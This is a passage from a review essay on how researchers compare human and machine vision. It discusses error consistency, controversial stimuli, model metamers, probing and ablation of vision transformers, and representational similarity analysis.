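2. Align the conditions for people and machines. Where this is impossible, as with a lifetime of visual experience, state the difference and allow for it in the analysis.
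3. Distinguish necessary from sufficient mechanisms, as with feedback in same-different judgements.
4. Test whether the finding holds elsewhere. Training on stylised images makes networks better at recognising distorted pictures, for example, but Funke and colleagues doubt that it would protect them against changes designed to mislead them.
5. Resist human bias when designing the experiment as well as when interpreting it. The choice of images and answer labels can strongly affect whether people seem to agree with a network about a misleading picture.

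## Do error patterns and specially designed images reveal more than accuracy?

A person and a classifier that each name 80% of a set of pictures correctly may fail on entirely different pictures. In the 1960s the psychologist David Green argued that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli, not just averages over many trials and people. He also expected accuracy to become a poor way to compare models of perception once they were more advanced. That has happened with ordinary photographs, which people and classifiers now both name almost perfectly.

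### Failing on the same pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned Green's idea into a measure called error consistency, which is how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Suppose the observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on a share of the images equal to

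expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Error consistency compares this with the agreement the experimenter observes:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers who are each 80% correct would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. If they agree on 76%, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

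The measure depends only on whether each answer is correct. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls the same cat a bottle, the measure counts them as agreeing because both are wrong.

Geirhos and his co-authors describe similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. They give the example of two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, whose outputs are perfectly consistent even though they sort a list by different steps.

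They draw a stronger conclusion from a low score, saying that zero consistency implies different strategies. This holds only if the errors depend on the pictures, because two people with the same strategy could fail on different pictures if their errors came from momentary lapses of attention. A network's consistency with people therefore needs to be compared with people's consistency with each other, as the 2020 study does.

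### How networks compare with people

The study compared human and network answers to silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images. The human answers came from ten people in the 2018 work on shape and texture. The networks were 16 standard convolutional networks and CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. CORnet-S led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well their activity predicts recordings from primate brains. The table gives average error consistency on 1,280 cue-conflict images.

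| Observers compared | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections, but its errors were less consistent with each person's errors than any two people's errors were with each other. Its errors were much closer to those of ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, so these connections do not by themselves make a network err as people do.

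Networks were also more consistent with one another than people were. The highest score, 0.793, was between a 121-layer DenseNet and an 18-layer ResNet on line drawings, even though the two differ in both depth and how their layers are connected. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, and that the networks seem to use fairly similar ones. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, by their own comparison with sorting algorithms.

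A larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or restyled pictures, collecting 85,120 human responses. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the sets, although people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds.

The errors changed less than the accuracies. On 12 of the sets, networks remained much less consistent with people than people were with each other, and more accurate networks were no more consistent. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), consistency rose almost in step with accuracy. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, had the most human-like errors. Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images and was far more accurate than people,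 but its errors were not much like theirs, so a large training set was not enough to make errors human-like.

The 2021 study also suggests that networks make similar errors because those trained on similar images may learn the same shortcuts. If so, two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on its stylised version, should make less consistent errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. ResNet-50's errors should also be more consistent with those of a vision transformer, which can learn the same shortcuts, than with those of a BagNet, which is limited to tiny patches. Geirhos and colleagues found evidence for both predictions. This shows that training images strongly influence which errors a network makes, but the networks could also share cues that aren't shortcuts.

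### How far to trust the score

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), a group that includes two of the three people who introduced the measure, show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ has a simple interpretation for observers of equal accuracy. If the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and responds independently on the rest, κ equals the share copied. In the example above, copying on 25% of the images and agreeing by chance on 68% of the rest gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, the observed agreement.

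When two observers differ in accuracy, κ has a ceiling below 1, because one must be right on some images that the other gets wrong. If a person gets 80% right and a network gets 95%, they must disagree on at least 15% of the images, so they agree on at most 85%. Chance agreement is 77%, so κ cannot exceed (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.35, however similar their strategies. With accuracies of 90% and 30%, the ceiling is 0.09.

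On cue-conflict images, people mostly name the shape and standard networks mostly do not. If shape counts as the right answer, that difference partly explains the low scores in the table. The networks' greater accuracy lowered the ceiling on κ for the 12 sets where they overtook people in 2021 and raised it for the five where they were catching up. Some of the contrast between the two groups of pictures may therefore come from the formula. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the copied share whatever the network's accuracy.

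The score is also imprecise. Klein and colleagues estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score many times on images drawn at random, with repeats, from the original set. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. That is roughly the difference between people and networks measured in 2021, with 160 to 640 images per condition.

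Averaging over many conditions makes the overall scores more precise, and the main 2021 finding that people are more consistent with each other than networks are with people still held. But every network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Brain-Score uses the same human data, and there a vision transformer trained with CLIP came first, but any of the top ten networks could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

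The 52 networks all date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the vision-language models of 2026. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision*, an undated summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, still describes the gap in error consistency as high despite progress with foundation models (large networks trained on broad collections of data).

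### Images on which two models disagree

Error consistency depends on which images the experimenter uses. If two models classify nearly all of them correctly, the images provide little evidence about which model is more like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore generated images that two models classify differently.

Suppose the aim is an image in which model A detects a 7 and model B a 3. A program starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase

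score = the smallest of *P*_A(7), 1 − *P*_A(3), *P*_B(3) and 1 − *P*_B(7),

where *P*_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to the image containing a 7. If A gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, while B gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.2 to the 7, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8. If both models detected only a 7, *P*_B(3) would be low and so would the score. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75.

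A person's judgment of such an image can match at most one of the two models. Seeing a 7 is evidence against B, and seeing no digit is evidence against both.

In the first experiment, 30 people looked at 720 controversial images made using nine digit-recognition models, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. Images designed to make two ordinary classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, although both classifiers were confident. One of these classifiers had even been trained on many pictures without digits.

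The model that best predicted people's ratings was generative, meaning it learns what images of each digit look like. It has a separate network for each digit and compares the probabilities they assign to the image. Golan and colleagues tested whether the separate networks explained its success by building an ordinary classifier in ten parts, one per digit. This did not make the classifier's judgments more like people's.

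The second experiment used small photographs in ten categories, seven models and 60 people. The best model was a hybrid trained both to label photographs and to estimate how probable an image is. It had the same design as one of the ordinary classifiers, which makes comparing those two more informative. But the hybrid also adjusted its representation of each image in 20 steps before answering, so the training may not explain the whole difference between them.

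Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include generative inference, in which the visual system evaluates what could have produced the image. Their results favour the generative and hybrid models over the rivals they tested. However, ordinary classifiers predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits better than the generative model did, and on the controversial photographs alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than networks trained on images altered to mislead them.

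No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other people did, so none of the candidates is a complete account of how people recognise these images. The experiment doesn't show which part of a model caused the shortfall. It also tested only one trained network per model, so a quirk of one training run could make a whole design look worse. Tartaglini and colleagues' work on sameness showed how much training runs can differ.

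### Images that a network treats as the same

In colour vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart because they produce the same response at some stage of the visual system. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created a counterpart for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

Feather and colleagues record the activity of one stage of a network as it processes a natural photograph. A program then starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until that stage responds almost exactly as it did to the photograph. The network's weights stay fixed. Later stages receive nearly the same activity for both images, so they respond alike, and the network gives both the same label. Earlier stages may still respond differently. Feather and colleagues accept a match only if it is far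 closer than the match between random pairs of training images.

If a stage of the network responds identically to a photograph and its metamer, it has discarded whatever distinguishes them, and no later stage can recover it. If people also ignore this information when they recognise objects, they should be able to name the object in the metamer. If they cannot, human recognition depends on something the network has discarded. The test requires only that people recognise the object. Requiring them to see no difference between the two images would be too strict for a network trained only to classify, because people may notice differences that have nothing to do with the category.

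Feather and colleagues tested ten visual networks in two experiments with 22 and 21 people, who chose among 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early network stages fairly well, but their accuracy fell for those from later stages and was close to chance for the last ones. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers to them showed no reliable pattern. Other ways of generating the images did not help. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did networks that recognise speech.

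Three of the networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. A network can therefore be among the best at predicting brain responses and still treat a photograph and an image that looks like noise as the same thing.

Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that each network is insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks respond to. Yet convolutional networks make very similar errors. Two networks can therefore fail on the same distorted pictures and still retain different information about them, which is good evidence that shared errors do not imply a shared mechanism.

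A later study, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), supports this inference. It generated images that several networks process like the original, switching between the networks every few steps. Late-stage metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but those made for several networks could look natural. Matching several networks evidently preserves more of the information people need to recognise an image.

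Adversarial training can make a network more like people by one measure but less like them by another. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in the 2023 results, adversarial training made metamers more recognisable than any other change did, though no change closed the gap. But in the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, networks with stronger adversarial training coped worse with random distortions.

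The images also depend on how researchers search for them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different method of finding images that a network treats alike. For standard networks, its late-stage images differed more from the original photographs than metamers did, but other networks recognised them far more often than they recognised metamers. So an unrecognisable metamer may not be typical of the images a network treats alike. This does not undermine the test, because a network that discards only what people ignore should produce no unrecognisable metamers.

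Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a stage that discarded nothing would pass. Its only metamer would be the original photograph, which people would recognise. A failure rules out the claim that a stage keeps all the information people use to recognise objects, and it shows how far into the network that information survives, but it does not identify what is missing. Someone defending the similarity between classifiers and people could also limit the claim to ordinary photographs, and noise-like images could not refute that.

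### The argument over prediction and experiment

Researchers often call deep networks the best models of human vision because they classify photographs most accurately and best predict people's errors and brain responses. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) disputes this, objecting that such scores do not test what causes a response. Most of the data come from natural images not altered to test a hypothesis, so a good prediction doesn't show which image features produced it.

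Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that uses traces of the camera to tell pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so this network could agree with people on most photographs. It might even be more accurate than a network that used the animals themselves. An experimenter can distinguish the two networks by photographing the same animal with both kinds of camera, which would change the first network's answers but not those of people or the second network.

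*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* describes an experiment in which a network classified objects as well as people did until the experimenters swapped the relation between an object's parts, moving the part that had been above to below. People changed their classification, but the network did not. It had apparently relied on the parts, which were enough to predict the category during training.

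*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* therefore urges theorists to build models that explain experiments in which researchers vary one thing to test a hypothesis, instead of competing to make the best predictions. The criticism also applies to error consistency. The 2021 study used deliberately distorted pictures, but its overall score averages over all 17 sets, so it cannot show which change in a picture altered a network's answers.

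However, an experiment that varies one factor tests a cause only if the change affects nothing else that the network might respond to, which is hard to achieve. Even the matched pairs of outlines that Funke and colleagues built contained a cue that BagNet could use.

The journal published the article with 29 commentaries and its authors' response. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended deep networks as a general framework for modelling in psychology, arguing that they already let researchers study the whole range of representations and processes behind human cognition without neglecting individual phenomena. This is a reasonable defence of networks as a research tool, because separate theories for every psychological finding might never combine into a system that can recognise a photograph. But the framework can produce many different networks, so its flexibility isn't evidence that any particular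 one works as people do.

Another commentary, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), accepts much of the criticism. It argues that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as networks get larger and more accurate, and proposes fixing this with better training data and learning algorithms. The 2021 results seem more encouraging, since networks trained on more images made more human-like errors on five of the sets. Both could be right, because a network's errors can become more human-like even if its strategy does not.

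Several of the researchers who wrote the original article later made the experiments they wanted easier to run. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) provides images for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology, with code for varying the images. Researchers can compare a network's activity for different images, record how it classifies unfamiliar ones, or train a decoder to extract an answer from its activity.

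*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) used 22 MindSet tests alongside clinical ones. Some of the MindSet tests concern the perception of partly hidden objects. Another concerns Weber's law, the principle that the smallest difference in length people notice grows in proportion to the length. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so current models may not have the same deficits.

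The disagreement continued in 2025 and 2026. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) argues the claim in its title. The January 2026 post on severe testing quotes Bowers and his colleagues, who blame peer review for encouraging research that emphasises similarities between networks and people. That may be true in general, but the original studies of error consistency and metamers both reported large differences and appeared in prominent venues.

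Some recent work also meets the demand for controlled experiments. Watanabe reversed the elements that cause an illusion, and Li and colleagues moved one distant dot without changing anything near the gap.

### What answers alone can settle

Behaviour can rule out a proposed mechanism when a model produces a result that the mechanism could not produce. For example, SigLIP's success with visual anagrams rules out a procedure that ignores how the pieces of a picture are arranged. This works only if the mechanism is described precisely enough to exclude some results. "Contour integration" alone excludes so little that even ResNet-50's failure on white lines did not rule it out.

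Behaviour can also be evidence for one mechanism over a specific rival if the two predict different answers to the same image. Using controversial stimuli is an efficient way to obtain such images, but the results can support a model only over the others in the comparison.

Researchers cannot use answers alone to tell apart two procedures that always give the same output, as the two sorting algorithms do. Response times do not help with a standard classifier either. The metamer test uses more than the network's answers, because researchers have to read the activity at a chosen stage of the network to create the images.

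## What does looking inside the network add?

Researchers can record and change any number that an image classifier computes, so they do not have to infer its procedure from its answers alone. But they can have all the numbers without understanding them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks from within, separates describing what a network's activity represents from explaining how its parts interact to produce behaviour, and researchers can do the first without the second.

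### Present or used?

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activity to find out what information the activity contains. If *f* is the list of activities for one patch of an image, the simplest probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *f* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes *w* and *b* but not the network. If the probe then correctly labels new patches, for example as object or background, the network's activity contains information that predicts the label.

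A probe may succeed by using something other than the property the researcher had in mind. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a probe could do well by using only a patch's position. Testing it on images in which position no longer predicts the label would reveal this. The probe might also compute most of the answer itself, because even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in the image. Training the same kind of probe on an untrained network shows how much of the accuracy depends on what the network has learned.

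Even a well-controlled probe cannot show that later layers use the information it finds. Some convolutional networks hold more information about shape than their answers reflect. To find out what a network uses, a researcher has to change its activity and record what happens to the answer. One such intervention, ablation, removes or neutralises part of the network. Others add something to the activity or copy in activity from another image. Interventions also need controls, because a large enough change can impair the network in general. Making a comparable change that should have no effect, or the same change to another part, helps show whether the effect is specific.

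### Same or different, layer by layer

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, used both methods on vision transformers they had trained further to judge sameness. In the simpler task, each image contains two objects, which count as the same if they match in both shape and colour. In the harder task, each image contains two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "same" if both pairs match or neither does, so a network must judge each pair before it can compare them. Children under six struggle with such tasks, but transformers pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 got at least 97% of new images right on both.

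In the first half of the CLIP transformer, most attention heads drew information from patches of the same object. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked next, followed in the harder task by attention to the other pair. A person working through the task step by step might use the same order. A feedback network can be unrolled into layers, so a network without backward connections could carry out such a sequence across its layers, and these attention patterns are evidence that one learned to. Other transformers did not learn this sequence. One trained from random weights on the simpler task had almost no heads that stayed within an object, and one pretrained with DINO showed no clear order on the harder task.

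Attention patterns show where a head takes information from, but not what that information is. Lepori and colleagues therefore looked for one part of the network's activity that carried only shape and another that carried only colour. Given two objects that differed only in shape, they copied in shape information from a different image so that the two should match. In the early layers this changed the answer to "same", and the equivalent swap worked for colour. From layer 5 onwards, the swaps did no better than chance.

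They also replaced the shape or colour information with values that no real object had produced. The network handled sums of two objects' representations well and blends less well, but it failed with random numbers. It had evidently not memorised particular objects, but its comparison did not work for arbitrary inputs.

The harder task gives the clearest example of information that is present but apparently no longer used. Lepori and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to read whether a pair was the same or different. Its accuracy reached its maximum at about layer 5 and stayed there to the end of the network. They then used the probe's own weights to intervene. If *d* is the direction in the activity that the probe associates with "different", they replaced the activity *f* of a matching pair with

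*f*′ = *f* + *d*.

At layer 5, this reliably made the network respond as if the pair differed. It stopped working in deeper layers, although the probe could still decode the judgement there. The control, adding the direction that agreed with what the pair already showed, had little effect at any layer.

After layer 6, the objects' patches directed nearly all their attention to the background, and Lepori's team suggests that processing had moved to certain background patches. If so, the probe would still find the judgement at the objects even though the network no longer used it there. But a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the later layers might use the judgement in a form that the probe's direction does not capture.

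The team also tried to produce the two stages by training. Starting from random weights, they rewarded a transformer for keeping shape and colour separate, for directing its attention in the expected order, or for both. On the simpler task, either reward raised accuracy on new images from 76.5% to about 94%. On the harder task, accuracy was 50.1% without rewards, 54.4% with only the first, 50.1% with only the second and 94.1% with both. A network may therefore fail a same-different test because it has trouble representing the objects or because it has trouble comparing them, and one could not tell which from its score.

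### Edges that continue across patches

The tests with closed outlines and fragmented objects did not settle whether networks join separate pieces of a line. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) looked for the parts of a network that might do this. They studied seven vision transformers. Two had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the rest had learned from captions or from images without labels.

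They began with object binding, the process of joining features into objects. Each image showed two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart. A probe received the activities *x* and *y* of two patches and computed the probability that they belonged to the same blob:

*p* = σ(*x* *W* *y*ᵀ + *b*).

*W* is a table of learned weights that lets the probe compare every activity in one patch with every activity in the other. Because the blobs had the same shape and colour, the probe could not rely much on similarity.

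Tartaglini and Lepori trained the probes on intact blobs, then tested them on scrambled blobs, in which they had either rotated each patch in place or shuffled the patches within the blob. Both changes break up the outline but keep the patches' content and the area they cover. The best accuracies were 90.4% to 99.0% on intact blobs, depending on the network, and 81.3% to 87.3% on scrambled ones. The gap between intact and scrambled images was generally larger for open curves, at 9 to 17 percentage points.

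Always giving the more common answer would score only 50.1%, so most of the probes' success did not depend on a continuous outline. Patches of the same blob also tend to be closer together, and the probes probably used that. The gap may overstate the role of continuity, because the probes' training included no scrambled images. ResNet-50 failed on white lines after training on dark ones, and a probe could likewise fail on unfamiliar activity. Training new probes on the scrambled images would show how much of the gap remains.

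The next experiment looked for individual heads that respond to continuous edges. Tartaglini and Lepori took one patch on the edge of a blob and moved its content step by step out of line with its neighbours. At each displacement *t*, they measured how much attention the neighbouring edge patches paid to it. They then repeated the measurement with the patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, which keeps its pixels and position but breaks the edge. The continuity sensitivity index of a head is

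*S*(*t*) = attention to the patch / attention to the rotated patch,

with values below 1 raised to 1. If a head gives the patch 0.24 of its attention when the edge continues and 0.03 when it does not, the index is 8. A head that responds only to nearness or to the patch's colours would have an index of about 1.

All seven networks had heads with a high index, mostly in the first four layers. These heads' index peaked when the edge lined up and fell as the patch moved away. In two untrained networks of the same design, the index was 1 in every layer except the first, so the sensitivity comes mostly from training. The same heads tended to score highly on blobs, open curves and photographs of objects, with an average correlation of 0.664 between image types across each network's 144 heads. The heads are therefore unlikely to respond only to a peculiarity of the blobs.

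To test whether these heads help with binding, Tartaglini and Lepori ablated five at a time. For each layer they probed, they chose the five highest-scoring heads from the layers before it and replaced each head's output with its average output. Since intact outlines offer continuity and scrambled ones do not, removing the heads should do more harm to the probe on intact images. They defined

selectivity = loss of accuracy on intact images − loss of accuracy on scrambled images.

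Selectivity is the loss on intact images minus the loss on scrambled ones, so losses of 10 and 3 percentage points would give a selectivity of 7. In every network, removing the continuity heads hurt performance on intact images more in at least one layer, though not at every layer. As a control, the researchers removed 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. In at least one layer per network, removing the continuity heads was typically more selective than removing random heads.

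"At least one layer" is a weak standard. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, they would still land in the top quarter of all sets with probability 0.25 at any given layer, and with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94 at least once in ten independent layers. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but choosing the best layer still makes a positive result much easier to obtain. But many networks have more than five heads that respond to continuity, and some random sets probably included them, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. Tartaglini and Lepori call the ablation results "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

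All these ablations measured the accuracy of a probe. Even a large, selective effect would show only that the heads help build information about which patches belong together, not that a classifier uses this information to name an object.

### Figure and ground

Another part of perceptual organisation is deciding which region of an image is the object, or figure, and which is the background, or ground. People tend to see a region as the figure if it is surrounded by another region or bulges outwards. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the same cues matter in 25 vision transformers. The researchers trained probes on photographs to label each patch as figure or ground, then applied them to artificial images without further training.

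The researchers first filled the figure and background of each photograph with random textures or colours. If the probes depended on texture, they should have failed on these images. The researchers then used shapes designed to test one cue at a time. For comparison, they calculated how well simple rules would do, such as choosing a region by its area or distance from the centre. They also trained a second set of probes directly on each kind of artificial image. The table gives the percentage of patches labelled correctly, with the range across all 25 networks.

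| Test images | Best simple rule | Probes trained on photographs | Probes trained on the same kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92.4 | 95.8–98.2 | – |
| Random textures | 94.4 | 85.8–98.6 | 96.4–99.7 |
| Surrounded shape | 72.1 | 78.7–98.6 | 96.7–99.9 |
| Convex region | 55.0 | 55.5–73.0 | 87.9–97.7 |
| Parallel edges | 62.7 | 49.8–65.2 | 78.4–91.8 |
| Symmetric region | 52.3 | 50.1–56.7 | 60.7–81.8 |

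Probes on untrained networks did much worse on photographs than those on trained ones, so the information depends on learning. On the random textures, a rule based on area got 94.4% and only 16 of the 25 networks did better, so these results alone are not decisive evidence for shape cues. The rule is idealised because it receives the true borders of the regions, but a network that separates textures could come close to it. The surrounded shapes are stronger evidence, because the simple rules did much worse on them and the probes for every network beat those rules.

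Activity in these networks clearly distinguishes the convex side of a patch, but convexity seems only loosely connected to whatever separates objects from backgrounds. Probes trained to find the convex side succeeded in 88% to 98% of patches, while probes trained on photographs labelled that side as figure much less reliably. Symmetry has even less influence than convexity.

The study included no interventions, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot show how figure-ground information affects anything else a network does. A weak result also does not rule out that a network has this information, because a more powerful probe might find it.

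Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, intervened in BEiT, a masked-image model. They made 10,000 pictures of darts, four-sided shapes with a notch in one side, and hid the notch. BEiT could restore the notch, leaving a concave shape, or fill it in to make a convex triangle. It usually made the triangle.

BEiT fills a hidden patch by choosing from a fixed set of visual tokens, each standing for a possible patch. This allowed the researchers to calculate how much each attention head directly favoured one completion:

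contribution = score added to dark tokens − score added to light tokens.

A positive contribution favours the triangle. The total stayed close to zero through most of the network, and a clear preference for the triangle appeared only in the last layer. In the first layer (layer 0), head 9 stood out from the other heads by making a small but consistent positive contribution. Some later heads contributed much more in either direction, and head 6 in layer 9 favoured the notch.

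Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the output of head 9 in layer 0 by 0.3. BEiT's predictions had been closer to the triangle, but after this change they were closer to the notched dart, and the example reconstruction shows the notch restored. This is direct evidence that the head affects the completion. Because the head's own contribution was small, they suggest that it introduces a slight early bias, which later layers turn into a decision.

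Their evidence is weaker on whether the head specifically handles convexity. They tested several heads, each with multipliers from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, but their results section covers only head 9. Without figures for the others, readers can't tell how unusual its effect is. A simpler explanation is that weakening the head may have just made BEiT less likely to draw anything dark. The darts are dark on a light background, so restoring the notch means filling the hidden area with the background colour, and a general bias against dark would look like a preference for concave shapes. Hiding part of a triangle's solid interior would test this, because a model that had changed only in how it treats convexity should still fill that area in dark.

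The experiment also used only one kind of synthetic shape and one model, which is not a classifier. In the study of 25 transformers, probes for the two original BEiT models labelled the convex side as figure in only 63% and 66% of patches. This suggests the strong preference for triangles may not extend to other tasks.

### Several explanations for one network

Someone who could observe only responses could not distinguish Anderson's rival models. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this problem can persist even when researchers can inspect and change every unit.

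Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR. This function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One procedure for computing it checks whether at least one input is 1 and then excludes the case where both are. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accepts either. An explanation of the network has to specify a procedure and where in the network each step takes place.

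Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They tried every possible part and found 85 perfect circuits. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its units as logical steps consistent with the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching the network for places where their steps might occur. They counted a match as perfect only if changing an intermediate result in the procedure always had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each procedure. The exchange of shape and colour in same-different judgements uses this kind of test, so a successful exchange does not guarantee that only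 the proposed procedure fits.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. These networks are tiny compared with an image classifier. Méloux's team concedes that the problem might disappear in large models, but thinks anyone who expects this should show why.

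The numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by a single unit count as different explanations, although for many purposes they would be versions of the same one. The test for circuits is lenient too, because a part that can do a job alone may not be the part that does it in the whole network. Researchers can also require that the units left out of an explanation have no effect on the answer, and Méloux and colleagues consider such stricter criteria promising. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

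They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. An explanation that predicts what an intervention will do is useful even if another explanation predicts the same result. Someone who wants to change how BEiT completes a dart needs to know only that weakening head 9 works. But inferring contour integration from a test score means concluding that the network uses that procedure and not another, so rival explanations matter there.

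Interventions can also mislead by creating activity that no image would produce. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate over whether some interventions activate pathways that are normally dormant. If so, an intervention could change the network's answer through a pathway that the network does not use for ordinary images. Checking that the altered activity resembles activity from real images would reduce this risk.

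### Similar patterns from different features

To connect a network with human vision, researchers often compare its activity with recordings from brains. The difficulty is that a brain area and a network layer have different parts, so there is no obvious way to match them one to one. Representational similarity analysis avoids this by comparing distances. For every pair of images *i* and *j*, the researcher measures how different the activity is in each system, then calculates

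score = correlation of *D*₁(*i*, *j*) with *D*₂(*i*, *j*) over all pairs,

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the differences in the first and second system. If both systems respond similarly to two dogs and very differently to a dog and a bicycle, the score will be high. *Representational geometry* presents this as a great practical advantage, because finding a direct match between brain cells and network units is difficult and usually takes extra data.

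Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed how two systems that treat their inputs differently can get a high similarity score. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each picture is described by two features. The first system responds to the distance between two pictures, and the second only to the angle between them as seen from (0, 0). Pictures at (4, 1) and (5, 1) are close together and in almost the same direction. A third at (1, 4) is far from both and in a different direction, so the two systems agree on which pairs are similar.

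Replacing the third picture with one at (8, 2) ends the agreement between the two systems, although neither system has changed. The new picture lies in the same direction as (4, 1) but about four units away from it, so the second system treats these two pictures as identical and the first treats them as quite different.

Dujmović and colleagues obtained both results in a simulation of this kind. With one set of imaginary birds and bicycles, the two systems had highly correlated distances, which the team calls a mimic effect. With dogs and aeroplanes, the correlation was low, a modulation effect caused by the choice of images. They argue that commonly used image sets could plausibly produce misleadingly high scores, because the categories in those sets form a hierarchy. For example, two systems could both separate animals from vehicles while using different features.

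A later paper from the same group, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), reports high similarity scores between systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways. Scores can also understate what networks have in common. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared networks that each computed two features of their input. Networks computing the same features should have had the most similar activity, but biases in how they represented different features distorted this pattern. A similarity score can therefore be a poor guide to what two networks compute, even in experiments where the researcher knows exactly what that is.

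The choice of similarity measure adds to the uncertainty. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures match different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that the method cannot determine which match is relevant to recognising objects. A low score on well-chosen images can still count against a proposed match, and a high score that persists after changes to the features in question is better evidence for a match than a high score on an arbitrary collection of photographs.

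### From the network's mechanism to the human one

Even if researchers showed that a transformer classifier recognises objects with the help of attention heads that respond to continuous edges, they would need evidence about people at the same level of detail to show that human vision uses the same mechanism. Both might broadly favour neighbouring edges that line up, but at a finer level the transformer compares square patches on a fixed grid, which has no obvious counterpart in human vision.

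Lepori and colleagues note that the stages of same-different judgement in their transformers loosely resemble biological vision, in which a first sweep of activity forms a representation of the image and feedback then allows relations to be judged. The transformers have no feedback connections, so any match is in the order of the steps, not in the parts that carry them out. The study of figure-ground probes included no human participants, and its researchers make no strong claim about similarity to people.

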